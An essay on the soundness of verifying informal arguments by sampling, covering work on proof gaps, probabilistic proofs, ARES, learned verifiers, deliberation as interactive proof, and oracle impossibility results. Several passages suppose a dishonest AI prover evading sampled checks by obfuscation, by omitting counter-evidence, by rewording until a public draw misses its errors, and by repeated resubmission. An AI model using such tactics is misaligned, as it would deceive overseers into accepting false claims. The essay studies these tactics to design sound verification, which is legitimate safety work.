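Like most published proofs, the potato proof leaves much for the reader to fill in. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguished three kinds of gap, and Hamami quotes his definitions. An author leaves an *enthymematic* gap by not writing out the full proof he has in mind, often because readers can easily supply the rest. He leaves an *untraversed* gap if he hasn't tried to verify directly that every step follows by a basic inference, and an *inferential* gap if what he has in mind is not a proof.

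All three can look the same on the page, with a premise, a conclusion and perhaps the word "clearly" between them. A judge who samples such a step has to reconstruct the missing reasoning to find out whether it exists, which can be very hard. Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 journal editors about how mathematicians check papers, quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos's remark that finding a mistake in an informal proof can take decades or even centuries. A dishonest prover could exploit this by writing an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that nobody can find efficiently.

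Hamami objects that Fallis's list omits gaps that appear when standards change. Euclid, for example, read some facts directly off his diagrams. Readers accepted these steps for about two thousand years, but mathematicians now regard them as incomplete. Competent judges can therefore disagree about the same step, unlike verifiers who read the same bits of an encoded proof.

Sampling provides probabilistic evidence, and mathematicians refuse to accept a theorem on such evidence, however strong, even though they accept proofs with gaps. In his *Response to "What Is the Goal of Proof?"* (2002), Fallis suggests that perhaps none of their aims in seeking knowledge satisfactorily explains this refusal.

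Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, discusses one of Fallis's main examples, the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. A computer picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. If the number being tested is not prime, the calculation will reveal this for at least three quarters of the smaller numbers, so the chance that ten random picks all miss it is below one in a million. The evidence against a false claim is already spread across the smaller numbers, without any encoding. Michael Rabin had to prove a theorem to establish this, and no comparable result holds for the footbridge memo.

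Easwaran defends the mathematicians' refusal on the grounds that ordinary proofs have *transferability*, meaning that an expert can become convinced just by considering the steps. The record of a Miller–Rabin test lacks this property because the reader also has to trust that the picks were random. Fallis, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, later acknowledged that his argument had considered only the aims of individual mathematicians. Sampled checks of prose also lack transferability. A council officer who checks 30 random sentences of a long memo knows how she chose them, but her colleagues have to trust her account.

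### The redundancy that informal proofs have

Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, accepts the standard view but thinks it makes the success of mathematics hard to explain. If a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging every step correctly is 37% for 100 steps and less than 2% for 400. Yet readers reliably assess many long proofs. Avigad attributes this to how mathematicians work: they minimise the information a reader has to check, make their errors easier to detect, and give the reader more than one way to confirm a result.

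Stating a claim generally can expose errors, because readers can test it on examples they know. Suppose a proof about symmetries uses the rule (ab)² = a²b², which is correct for ordinary numbers. A reader can try it on an equilateral triangle, with a and b as flips about two different axes. Doing each flip twice leaves the triangle as it was, so a²b² changes nothing. But (ab)² means alternating the two flips until each has been done twice, and that leaves the triangle rotated. The reader can therefore see that the rule is false for symmetries without following the rest of the proof.

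Mathematicians also prove important results many times. They have published more than 200 proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers. Avigad notes that if a result can be reached in three ways, each with an independent 25% chance of failing, all three fail only one time in 64.

Other kinds of argument can have this redundancy. In November, engineers could load the footbridge with sandbags weighing as much as 200 people. The result wouldn't depend on the June inspection or on what "major" means, so it could expose errors that a reader of the memo would miss.

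Larvor objects that Avigad's strategies have nothing to do with formal derivations, so they support rival views of proof equally well. Most of them would also be good advice for a lawyer or a historian, so they don't explain why mathematics is so much more reliable than law or history. Avigad could reply that he meant only to make a start, but the objection shows that these strategies alone don't provide mathematical certainty.

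Sampling prose is also harder when the verifier can't trust the prover. Avigad describes authors who want readers to find their mistakes. A model trying to get the council to accept a false claim can leave out the sandbag test, or offer three arguments that all rely on the same faulty inspection. If the inspection has a 25% chance of being wrong, so does the conclusion, however many arguments the model builds on it. The redundancy in informal proofs protects readers against honest mistakes, but soundness requires protection against the most misleading text a prover could write.

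### Restating the argument many times

Asking the model to restate its argument 100 times in different words, as a way to create redundancy, doesn't make an error easier to find if every version repeats it. If every version says that the rated load is 200 people, a judge who compares them will find no conflict. Drawing sentences at random from all 100 versions doesn't help either, because 100 of the 1,000 sentences are false and each draw has the same one in ten chance of finding the error as before. For an argument with one bad step in a thousand, the chance per draw remains one in a thousand, however many copies the model makes.

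Restating an argument does help catch random slips. If a prover writes 200 in some versions and 20 in others, the verifier can look for the error where the versions disagree. But a prover can avoid such disagreements by repeating the same error in every version.

The verifier could more usefully ask for other facts that must be true if the argument is right. A rated load of 200 has consequences for the beams, the foundations and the original drawings, and the verifier can compare some of these with independent records. The model might still select only consequences that fit its argument.

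An encoding makes it much harder for a dishonest prover to hide an error. A changed entry in a parity table conflicts with other entries, and the prover can avoid every conflict only by writing the table for a different proposed solution. If that solution fails even one equation, checking a random sum of the equations detects the failure half the time.

Restating a memo 100 times does not produce anything like that random sum. The closest equivalent in English would be to ask whether an odd number of some 500 sentences are false, which a judge could answer only by judging all 500.

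## What would a theory of soundness for informal arguments need?

A theory of soundness for informal arguments would let a reader who had checked a few steps say how often a false claim would pass that check. Computer scientists have such a theory for encoded proofs. It has eight parts, and a theory for informal arguments would need a counterpart to each.

| What the theory must supply | The counterpart in an encoded proof |
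|---|---|
| A definition of a step and its premises | The verifier's coin tosses select a few bits and one condition on them |
| A standard for accepting a step | The condition holds or fails, by arithmetic |
| The judge's error rates | Zero |
| A rule for combining uncertainty about steps | None needed, because no step is uncertain |
| A measure of distance from a good argument | The smallest share of symbols that would have to change |
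| A theorem from accepted steps to the conclusion | Every text for a false claim fails at least a fixed share of the checks |
| A model of what the prover knows, and when | The prover fixes the text before the verifier tosses any coins |
| Completeness | A fast procedure turns any ordinary proof into an encoded one that always passes |

### What counts as a good step

A definition of a step is of little use without a standard for accepting steps. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the pavement as the sun sets. A language model might put the probability that she is going for an evening run at 0.85. If steps must be certain, this one fails, and so do most steps in any argument about people. If a probability of 0.8 is enough, it passes, but ten such steps in a row may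 leave the conclusion with little support. So a sensible standard depends on how many steps the argument has and how their uncertainties combine.

Distance from a good argument is also hard to define. It could be the share of steps that are bad or, as in the tests for encoded proofs, the share of the text that would have to change to make it valid. In prose these two numbers can be very different. In the footbridge memo with the wrong rated load, one sentence in ten is bad, but fixing the memo takes three changes, because correcting the load also makes sentences 9 and 10 false. In an argument of 1,000 steps, 900 might depend on one wrong number. A good version would then differ in almost every line, but checking one step at random would find the error only one time in 1,000.

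The linearity test works because a table at distance d from the nearest linear function fails it with probability at least d. Ordinary prose has no such link between an argument's distance from correctness and the chance of detecting an error. A theory would need either a format that creates this link or a restriction to arguments where a false conclusion requires many bad steps. The second option is the idea behind robust arguments.

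If the premises are true and every step preserves truth, the conclusion is true, so an argument from true premises to a false claim contains at least one bad step. This is easy to prove but hardly helps a verifier who samples, because a sample can easily miss a single bad step. To support the conclusion from a sample of accepted steps, a theory must show that any such argument contains many bad steps, whatever the prover writes, which is harder to prove. If the standard for a step is anything weaker than certainty, even the guarantee of one bad step fails, because small doubts add up.

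### Adding up small doubts

The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much doubt a valid argument can pass from its premises to its conclusion. Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, u. Adams's theorem states that the conclusion C of a valid argument is no more uncertain than its premises put together:

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

The proof is short. In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The theorem also covers doubtful steps if each counts as an extra premise of the form "if these statements are true, so is the next".

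If two premises each have an uncertainty of 1%, a conclusion they entail has an uncertainty of at most 2%. With 100 such premises the bound is 100%, so the conclusion could be certainly false. No better bound holds without further assumptions. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the statement that a given ticket will lose has an uncertainty of 1%. Together, the 100 statements of this kind entail that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false.

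If each of the 100 premises is 99% likely to be true and they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 37%, as in Avigad's example of a reader who judges 100 steps. The conclusion may be more probable than that, since it can be true even if a premise is false. If the premises are either all true or all false, the probability that all are true is 99%. The same 100 judgements can therefore justify almost any degree of confidence, depending on how their errors are related.

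Adams's bound assumes nothing about how errors in the premises are related, but it sets a very strict standard. For a reader to be 95% sure of a conclusion that rests on 100 premises, the premises' average uncertainty must be 0.05% or less. Assuming independence relaxes this only to 0.051%, and that strong assumption is hard to defend when one model wrote all the steps or one judge checked them. Assuming that the premises are either all true or all false gives the most lenient requirement, but a prover can violate that assumption by making unrelated errors.

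Adams and Howard Levine later proved a sharper bound for arguments with redundancy. If a conclusion still follows after any nine of its 100 premises are removed, it can be false only if at least ten premises are false. Its uncertainty is then at most a tenth of the sum of the premises' uncertainties. When each premise has an uncertainty of 1%, the bound is 10% instead of 100%. This holds even if the premises aren't independent.

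All these figures assume that somebody knows how uncertain each premise is. In practice, a judge estimates this and makes two kinds of error. Suppose the judge passes 20% of bad steps and flags 5% of good ones. If a tenth of an argument's steps are bad, the judge will flag a randomly chosen step with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 12.5%. For a perfect argument the probability is 5%, so a verifier who made 30 random checks and rejected at the first flag would accept it only 21% of the time.

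The verifier could count flags instead. It would need roughly 150 checks to tell a flag rate of 12.5% from one of 5%, with a 5% risk of error either way. But if only one step in a thousand is bad, the rates are 5.075% and 5%, and it would need about 900,000 checks to tell them apart, even if the judge's errors are independent.

A low average error rate isn't enough for soundness. A judge who passes only 1% of the bad steps in a test set might pass every bad step of one unusual kind, and a dishonest prover will look for that kind.

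### Judging steps from premises already found sound

You et al. propose a way to combine uncertain steps. Their concern is that an error in one step can spread to later ones. Suppose a model starts from x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 and writes 5x = 9x − 20, where the last number should be 21. It then concludes that x = 5. This follows from the faulty equation, so a judge given that equation as a premise may accept the conclusion.

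Their method, called ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), starts from an argument that someone has already divided into base claims and derived claims. It also needs an entailment model, which is a language model that estimates the probability that a set of premises supports a claim. One run has four steps:

1. Include each base claim with a stated probability, which may be 1.
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the claims included so far support the next derived claim, and record the answer.
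3. Include that derived claim as a premise with the same probability, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Go back to step 2 until no derived claims remain.

After N runs, the program averages the answers for each derived claim. This average is the claim's score, and a claim with a score below some threshold counts as an error.

Suppose the first derived claim contains an error, so the base claims give it only 5% support. The second derived claim has 90% support when the first is among its premises and 10% when it isn't. The second claim's score is then close to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. A judge who always saw the first claim would have given the second one 0.9.

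An exact score would require averaging over every possible set of premises, and the number of sets doubles with each claim. You and colleagues prove that all m estimated scores are within ε of their exact values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For one claim, the average of N runs is off by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2Nε²), and multiplying by m covers all the claims. With ten derived claims, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ln(400)/0.02 = 299.6, so 300 runs are enough. (You and colleagues list 265 runs for ten claims, which fits δ = 0.1.)

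ARES samples sets of premises, not which steps to read, so every run goes through every derived claim. For an argument with 1,000 derived claims, the bound rises to only 530 runs, but those runs contain 530,000 judgements. Reusing answers to repeated questions reduces the number of new judgements, and in the experiments the program needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number.

The guarantee covers only the averaging. It holds for any entailment model, even one that gives every claim a probability of 1, so that every argument gets a perfect score. The theorem therefore does not limit how often false claims are accepted. That depends on the entailment model's errors, which somebody has to measure.

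You et al. tested ARES on two collections of model-written reasoning, PRMBench and DeltaBench, and on two that they built. ClaimTrees contains chains of abstract rules, and CaptainCookRecipes contains cooking instructions. In both, they removed a rule or an ingredient to follow the resulting error through later steps. The table gives Macro-F1 scores, which weight sound and unsound steps equally, with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model.

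| Collection | ARES | Each step judged from all earlier ones | All steps judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 64.0% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| DeltaBench | 70.8% | 69.9% | 38.1% |
| ClaimTrees | 90.3% | 49.1% | 62.8% |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3% | 42.8% | 53.0% |

ARES averages 72.1%, and its large advantages are on the two collections built to contain spreading errors. On ClaimTrees it stayed at 89% or above for chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%. In the naturally occurring reasoning, errors spread less and annotators did not always mark where they had spread, so judging each step from all earlier ones did almost as well as ARES on DeltaBench. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES had the best score only on ClaimTrees. As You and colleagues acknowledge, the method can only improve on a model that already judges entailment well.

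### Verifiers learned from examples

ARES assumes that a judge is already available. *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples are needed to train such a judge, or verifier. The verifier reads a problem and the steps so far, then outputs yes if the latest step is a legitimate inference. It accepts an argument if it outputs yes at every step. The learner chooses from a set H of candidate verifiers, and the theory assumes that one of them is perfect.

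In what they call simple verification, the learner gets random arguments from some source, each with a label that marks its first bad step, if it has one. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, that candidate is wrong about at most a fraction ε of new arguments from the same source, provided the number of examples is at least

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

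For a million candidates, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, about 1,700 examples are enough. A candidate with an error rate above 1% has so little chance of agreeing with all the labels that even a million such candidates are unlikely to include one that does.

This result does not hold when a model revises its arguments in response to the verifier. For example, if the verifier rejects the seventh step, the model can rewrite it until a version passes. The guarantee does not cover the revised arguments because they no longer come from the source that supplied the training examples.

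Trustable verification is a stronger goal that requires the verifier to reject every faulty argument, however unusual, for all but a fraction ε of problems. A trusted reasoner supplies correct arguments for training. If each problem has only a few correct arguments and the learner sees them all, the same formula gives the number of problems needed. Every faulty argument departs from the correct ones at some step, so the learner can list every possible first departure and label it bad. This requires a finite set of possible steps, and it treats any correct argument that the trusted reasoner missed as faulty.

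If each problem has exactly one correct argument, a program can use such a verifier to find it. The program tries possible first steps until the verifier accepts one, then does the same for the second step, and so on. Learning to verify is then equivalent to learning to write the argument.

Most questions people argue about in prose have many correct arguments, and learning a perfectly sound verifier then takes a very large number of examples. Suppose the possible arguments fall into a million groups. Every argument is correct except those in one unknown group, and each candidate verifier rejects a different group. The learner sees only correct arguments, so each example rules out at most one candidate. After 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups remain unseen. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct arguments must accept arguments from many of these unseen groups, and Balcan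 and colleagues show that it accepts a faulty one with probability at least a third.

In such cases the number of examples must grow in proportion to |H| instead of its logarithm. Far fewer examples can be enough if the candidates have a helpful structure. For example, if the candidates differ only in which of 20 axioms they allow, there are about a million of them, but the number of examples needed grows with the number of axioms.

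*Verify to Amplify*, by Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), drops the assumption that arguments come from a fixed source. Arguments arrive one at a time, possibly from a model that adapts to the verifier, and an expert reveals the first bad step after each verdict. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it misses the first bad step or places it too late, and a completeness mistake if it places it too early.

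A verifier that follows the majority of the candidates still in play eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. With a million candidates, it can therefore make at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs. A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake may make 999,999 completeness mistakes. The paper's general bound gives the cases in between:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds, for a million candidates |
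|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

The effect is even larger for some sets of candidates. Suppose exactly one of a million arguments is faulty. A verifier that may never accept the faulty argument has to reject each argument until the expert clears it. A verifier allowed one soundness mistake can accept every argument until it accepts the faulty one, and can then reject that one from then on, so it makes one mistake in total. A theory for prose should probably allow a small soundness error, as the theory of encoded proofs does.

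The 2026 paper also shows how to use a learned verifier to improve a model. The system samples candidate next steps from the model, keeps one that the verifier accepts, and outputs "I don't know" if none passes after enough attempts. If the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, on its own it would complete a 50-step argument correctly about once in 10^15 attempts. With a good verifier it will usually succeed, and how often it produces faulty output depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes.

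The verifier has to learn from its own interactions with the model, though. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so records of its work don't include what the model does after such a rejection. In an example that Balcan and colleagues construct, the model is then likely to propose a bad step that is almost certainly missing from the training records.

Both papers define a correct step as one that an expert accepts, and they assume the expert can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. The verifier reads every step, so these results show how to obtain a good judge but don't show how to check an argument by reading only part of it. In the 2026 framework, the expert also decides whether a step has to make progress. If the expert doesn't require progress, a verifier could accept a series of valid but irrelevant steps.

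### Deliberation as an interactive proof

Neither ARES nor the learned verifiers bound the chance that a false conclusion survives a limited number of checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) do so in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September 2026. A person with limited time questions a model about a fixed claim, and only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim count as evidence. Their theorems need these conditions:

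- The claim is definitely true or false, and neither it nor the records it refers to change during the review.
- If the claim is false, a correctly executed check passes with probability at most q, whatever the model answers.
- The person executes each check correctly with probability at least c, whatever has happened so far and however the model presents its answer.
- If the claim is true and the model is honest, it gives an adequate answer with probability at least a.
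- The person has time for enough checks.

The person keeps a score that starts at 1. A false claim passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), which accounts for the person's mistakes. After each passed check, the person divides the score by this bound. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. To keep the soundness error at 5%, the person accepts the claim when the score reaches 20.

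This works because the score of a false claim does not rise on average. Each pass raises it, but a failure sets it to zero, and failures are frequent enough to cancel the gains. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The bound holds even if the model adapts its answers to what it has seen. For a true claim, the probability of acceptance after K checks is at least (ac)^K when a and c are the same throughout. Adding checks therefore makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives a true claim more chances to fail.

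The method works well when each check is likely to catch an error. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). Freivalds' check multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by the same random list of numbers, which takes much less work than repeating the whole calculation and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. As with the random sum of equations, the algebra ensures that any error shows up for many of the possible random choices.

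Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one direct multiplication, using assumed values for human reliability that nobody has measured in people. With these values, the five checks accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1% of the time. The direct multiplication would be exact if the person made no mistakes, but its assumed error rate is 6.2%, above the 5% target. It also meets the target if it is assumed to be only half as demanding.

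In the other example, an organizer checks a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. She lists 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks one at random each time. If a single requirement fails, a check finds it one time in 100. With c = 0.9, she needs 332 passed checks to reach a score of 20, and the guaranteed probability of accepting a schedule without conflicts falls below one in a trillion. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss a conflict at most 1% of the time.

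The theorems are correct for the schedule, but they add no evidence beyond what the checks provide. The 1 in 100 chance comes from a complete list of requirements, which an ordinary argument like the footbridge memo doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues say that each application has to supply the values of q, c and a, and that they have no method for finding these values in free conversation.

They also ran simulations with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the person's place and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of false initial answers and 67% of true ones without change. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of false answers and only 25% of true ones. Haiku made no prescribed checks and kept no score, so these runs do not test the theorems. But they suggest that challenging a model at will is a poor substitute for checks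 with a known chance of catching an error.

### Fixing the text before the draw

The prover must not be able to predict the sample while writing the argument. If the prover can reproduce the verifier's random numbers, the soundness error is 100% unless the verifier checks every place where a bad step could go.

The conference organizer avoids this by writing her list before the conversation and making a fresh draw from it each time. The model may see her earlier draws, because they give no information about the next one. She can also follow up anything that looks suspicious, as long as she keeps a fixed probability of a random check in each round and counts only that probability when she updates the score.

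Soundness is harder to guarantee when the prover can try again. Zhang and colleagues treat a revised answer as the start of a new review, and their theorems do not limit the total error over many reviews. If each review has a soundness error of 5%, a prover who submits 14 different faulty arguments for a false claim could have about a 51% chance of getting one accepted. The verifier can keep the total error below 5% over 14 reviews by limiting the error of each review to 0.36%. If a tenth of the steps in every faulty argument are bad, that takes about 56 checks per review instead of 30.

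### Convincing someone who did not draw the sample

Fallis's case for random evidence is strong for the person who drew the sample, because her procedure may have a lower error rate than reading a long proof while tired. Easwaran's objection that such evidence lacks transferability applies to people who did not draw the sample themselves.

In the Miller–Rabin test for primes, a dishonest author could make a composite number look prime by choosing which checks to publish. The test checks a number using smaller numbers, and for the composites that fool it most often, nearly a quarter of these smaller numbers fail to reveal that the number is composite. The author could try about 40 of them and publish only the ten that didn't reveal it. Readers could repeat all ten calculations and find them correct, but they couldn't tell the record from that of an honest test.

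A verifier can make the draw repeatable by using a public function that turns the argument's text into random-looking numbers. Anyone can then confirm which steps the function selects. But the prover can run the function too, and can reword a harmless sentence until the draw misses every bad step. At a soundness error of 5%, this takes about 20 attempts on average. To keep the total error at 1% against a million attempts, the verifier needs a soundness error of one in 10^8 per attempt. That takes about 18.4/e checks, where e is the fraction of steps that are bad, instead of the 3/e needed for a 5% error. When a tenth of the steps are bad, the verifier needs 184 checks instead of 30.

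The verifier can avoid most of that drawback by using a public event that nobody can predict. For example, the model could publish a commitment to its text on Friday, and Saturday's national lottery numbers would determine which steps the verifier checks. Readers then have to trust the lottery and the date of the commitment, but not the verifier's account of the draw. They can also judge the selected steps themselves, but unlike people who repeat a calculation, they may disagree about whether a step is good.

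This still falls short of transferability in Easwaran's sense, because no one can become convinced just by considering the steps. But if a council officer samples 30 sentences from a memo, a colleague who doubts her sample can draw 30 more. As long as the model hasn't changed the text, the second sample is as good as the first, and the colleague knows how it was chosen.

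## Can sampling work when every step needs a judgement?

Sampling can't work for every argument whose steps all need a judgement. Some claims depend on t separate judgements, and a verifier can't decide them with far fewer than t, however long or cleverly encoded the text it is given. Computer scientists proved this by modelling the judge as an oracle, a source of answers that anyone can query but nobody can inspect. Their proofs use claims that a single changed judgement can make false, so sampling might still work for other kinds of argument.

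### The judge as an oracle

A lawyer can say whether a precedent applies to a contract, but she can't write down a formula that gives her answer in every case. Someone who designs a proof system around her judgement can only ask her questions and use the answers, so they can model her as an oracle. This model makes her more reliable than she is, because an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and its answers count as correct by definition.

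The PCP construction does not work without a formula. Suppose there are two precedents, numbered 0 and 1, and two contracts, also numbered 0 and 1. Let J(x, y) be 1 if the lawyer thinks precedent x applies to contract y, and 0 if she doesn't. Her answers are J(0, 0) = J(1, 1) = 1 and J(0, 1) = J(1, 0) = 0.

To encode these answers, the prover needs a low-degree polynomial that agrees with all four, and 1 − x − y + 2xy does. At x = 3, y = 5, its value is 23, which becomes 2 in the field of remainders after division by 7. The verifier's tests rely on values at random points like this one. The lawyer can't supply the value, because there is no precedent 3 and no contract 5. Calculating it from her answers would require all four, so the verifier would save no judgements. A formal condition such as "x and y" avoids this problem because it becomes xy, and anyone can multiply 3 by 5.

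The prover could write out the polynomial instead, but the verifier would have no good way to test it against the lawyer's opinions. Suppose the prover changes J(0, 1) to 1 and encodes the false set of answers as 1 − x + xy. This polynomial differs from the true one at 36 of the field's 49 points, so the encoding does spread the error widely. But only one of those 36 points corresponds to a question the lawyer can answer, so the verifier has no true value to compare with the prover's at the other 35. The prover's table of values also passes every test of its form, because it correctly encodes a different set of answers.

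If the lawyer had already recorded all her judgements in a file that the verifier trusts, the prover could encode the file and the usual tests would work. But sampling was meant to save her from having to make all those judgements.

### The relativisation heuristic

A theorem about proof systems *relativises* if it stays true when all parties may query the same oracle. The PCP theorem does not relativise. Neither does IP = PSPACE, the theorem that interactive proofs, in which a prover and a verifier exchange messages, can establish exactly the claims that a computer can settle with polynomial memory. Chang, Chor and colleagues proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992) that this equality fails for almost every oracle, although it holds without one.

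Because of such failures, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall proposed the heuristic that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety (*The need to relativise in debate*, UK AI Security Institute alignment team, 26 June 2025). They have human verifiers in mind, and nobody can rewrite a person as a circuit or question her at points of a finite field.

They call this only a heuristic, partly because they haven't defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. Someone may find an application that breaks the heuristic, and the paper suggests this could be good, since non-relativising methods are often stronger. The heuristic covers only cases where something like human judgement does the verifying. When a program can check each step, as in a Lean proof, a verifier can use other techniques.

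A result that relativises isn't necessarily useful either, because a shared oracle represents human judgement and its limits but not what the models themselves are unable to work out. Still, designers can use the heuristic to rule out methods quickly. The PCP construction fails it, for example, while a debate between two competing models passes.

### The impossibility theorems

If one construction fails with an oracle, another might still work. Ruling this out requires a theorem that covers every possible proof system. Lance Fortnow published such a theorem for PCPs in 1994. He built an oracle relative to which, for every fixed k, some NP claims have no PCP whose verifier reads only about n^k symbols.

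Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, proved stronger results for a random oracle, which answers each new question by tossing a coin and gives the same answer if asked again. They considered deterministic and nondeterministic claims. A program can settle a deterministic claim in about t steps, counting each oracle query as one step. It can check a nondeterministic claim in about t steps once it is given the right evidence, called a witness.

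A verifier can always check a deterministic claim by running the whole computation, or a nondeterministic one by reading the whole witness. Without an oracle, PCPs do far better, with a constant number of reads and a running time that depends on t only through powers of log t. Chiesa and Liu show that, with a random oracle, some claims cannot be checked with o(t) work, meaning work that shrinks towards zero as a share of t when t grows. A verifier might still save a constant factor, such as half the work.

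Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) extended the impossibility to a weaker kind of proof system in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, which appeared at the Theory of Cryptography Conference in December 2025. (ROM stands for random oracle model.) A PCP must be sound against every possible text. Cryptographers often settle for a system that is sound against provers with limited computing power, who may be unable to find the few texts that would fool the verifier. The technical term for such a system is an "argument". Barbara and colleagues prove that this relaxation doesn't help, even if the prover and verifier can exchange messages over several rounds and each kind of error may be as high as 1/3.

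| Claims | Proof system | No system handles all such claims if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, t steps | PCP | the verifier runs in o(t) time | DTIME(t)^R ⊄ PCP(o(t), o(t))^R |
| Nondeterministic, t steps | PCP | the verifier reads o(t) symbols of the proof | NTIME(t)^R ⊄ PCP(poly(t), o(t))^R |
| Deterministic, t steps | Interactive argument | the verifier asks the oracle o(t) questions | DTIME(t)^R ⊄ IARG[vq = o(t)]^R |
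| Nondeterministic, t steps | Interactive argument | the prover sends o(t) bits | NTIME(t)^R ⊄ IARG[pc = o(t)]^R |

The superscript R means that everyone can query the random oracle, and ⊄ means that at least one claim of the first kind has no proof system of the second. In PCP(a, b), a limits the verifier's running time and b limits the number of proof symbols it reads. In the last two rows, vq is the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle and pc is the number of bits the prover sends. The second and fourth rows tightly limit the text but allow many judgements, since the verifier may ask the oracle any fixed power of t questions.

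### Two judges who differ once

The idea behind the deterministic results applies to the 1,000-step argument. Suppose the claim is that the judge accepts all 1,000 steps, and the claim is true. The honest prover writes a supporting text in any format, and the verifier accepts it after asking the judge about 20 of the steps.

If the verifier asks 20 questions about a 1,000-step argument, it asks about each step 2% of the time on average, so there is at least one step it asks about no more than 2% of the time. If a second judge rejects that step but agrees with the first judge about everything else, the claim is false by her judgement. But a dishonest prover can give the verifier exactly the same text, and the verifier can detect the difference only when it asks about that step. Its chance of accepting the false claim is therefore within two percentage points of its chance of accepting the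 true one.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the number of questions. If the verifier always accepts the honest text and asks q questions, it accepts the false claim with probability at least 1 − q/1,000. A soundness error of 5% therefore takes at least 950 questions. Checking 950 of the 1,000 steps at random would also find a single bad step with 95% probability, so no encoding does better than picking steps at random.

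The encoding can't help because the two judges differ in only one judgement. Its redundancy exposes a prover who alters part of a text, but here the prover alters nothing. Whether the claim is false depends on the judge's answer, which the verifier can learn only by asking the judge.

This example needs a judge who accepts every step. A judge who decided by tossing coins would almost never do that, so a verifier could reject every text and be right nearly all the time. To prove a result that holds for almost all oracles, Chang and colleagues used a different claim. In this setting, it would be that the judge accepts an odd number of the 1,000 steps. This claim is true for half of all judges, and changing any one of a judge's answers changes whether it is true. A verifier that asks the judge 20 questions will miss a change to one randomly chosen answer 98% of the time.

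The same claim illustrates how Barbara and colleagues show that a prover of limited power can produce the misleading text. When the number of accepted steps is even, the dishonest prover picks one step at random and pretends that the judge gave the opposite answer on it. It then runs the honest prover's program with that one answer changed. The program writes what an honest prover would have written for a judge that differed only in that answer, so cheating takes hardly any more work than honesty. In a conversation, the dishonest prover uses the same method to answer each message. Making it commit to its text in advance wouldn't stop it, because it never needs to change the text.

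### Why a short summary is not enough

The nondeterministic results concern a different saving, which is to reduce how much the verifier reads when plenty of judgements are available. The hard claim in Chiesa and Liu's proof is, in effect, that there is an argument whose steps all pass. If an argument is a string w of 1,000 bits, the judge answers questions of the form "In argument w, is step i good?", and w passes if she says yes for every i from 1 to 1,000.

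A judge who decides by tossing coins accepts any given argument with probability 1/2^1,000. There are 2^1,000 possible arguments, so on average one passes, and the chance that none does is about 37%. The verifier therefore can't succeed by always giving the same answer.

Suppose the prover can send only 100 bits, while the verifier can ask the judge a million questions. For simplicity, assume the verifier uses no randomness. There are 2^100 possible messages, and a million is less than 2^20, so across all possible messages the verifier asks about fewer than 2^120 arguments. Almost all of the 2^1,000 arguments therefore never appear in a question, whatever the prover sends.

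If no argument passes the judge, a sound verifier rejects every message. Now suppose the judge's answers change so that an argument the verifier never asked about passes. The claim is now true, but the verifier gets the same answers as before and still rejects every message, including the honest prover's, so completeness fails. The message is too short to identify the right argument, and searching for it without that help is hopeless, even with a million judgements. A summary one tenth as long therefore cannot replace every argument of this kind.

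### Where the theorems do not reach

These results concern the hardest claims of each kind, and an argument that somebody writes in practice may be much easier to check. The two-judge proof suggests when, because it needs a claim that can become false when a single answer changes. Suppose instead that the judge accepts at least 600 of the 1,000 steps when the claim is true and at most 400 when it is false. Any judge for whom the claim is true then differs from any judge for whom it is false on at least 200 steps. Twenty random questions miss all 200 only about 1% of the time, so the verifier would probably notice a switch between the two judges. Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocols for robust computations use distances like this one, and the impossibility theorems don't rule out such protocols.

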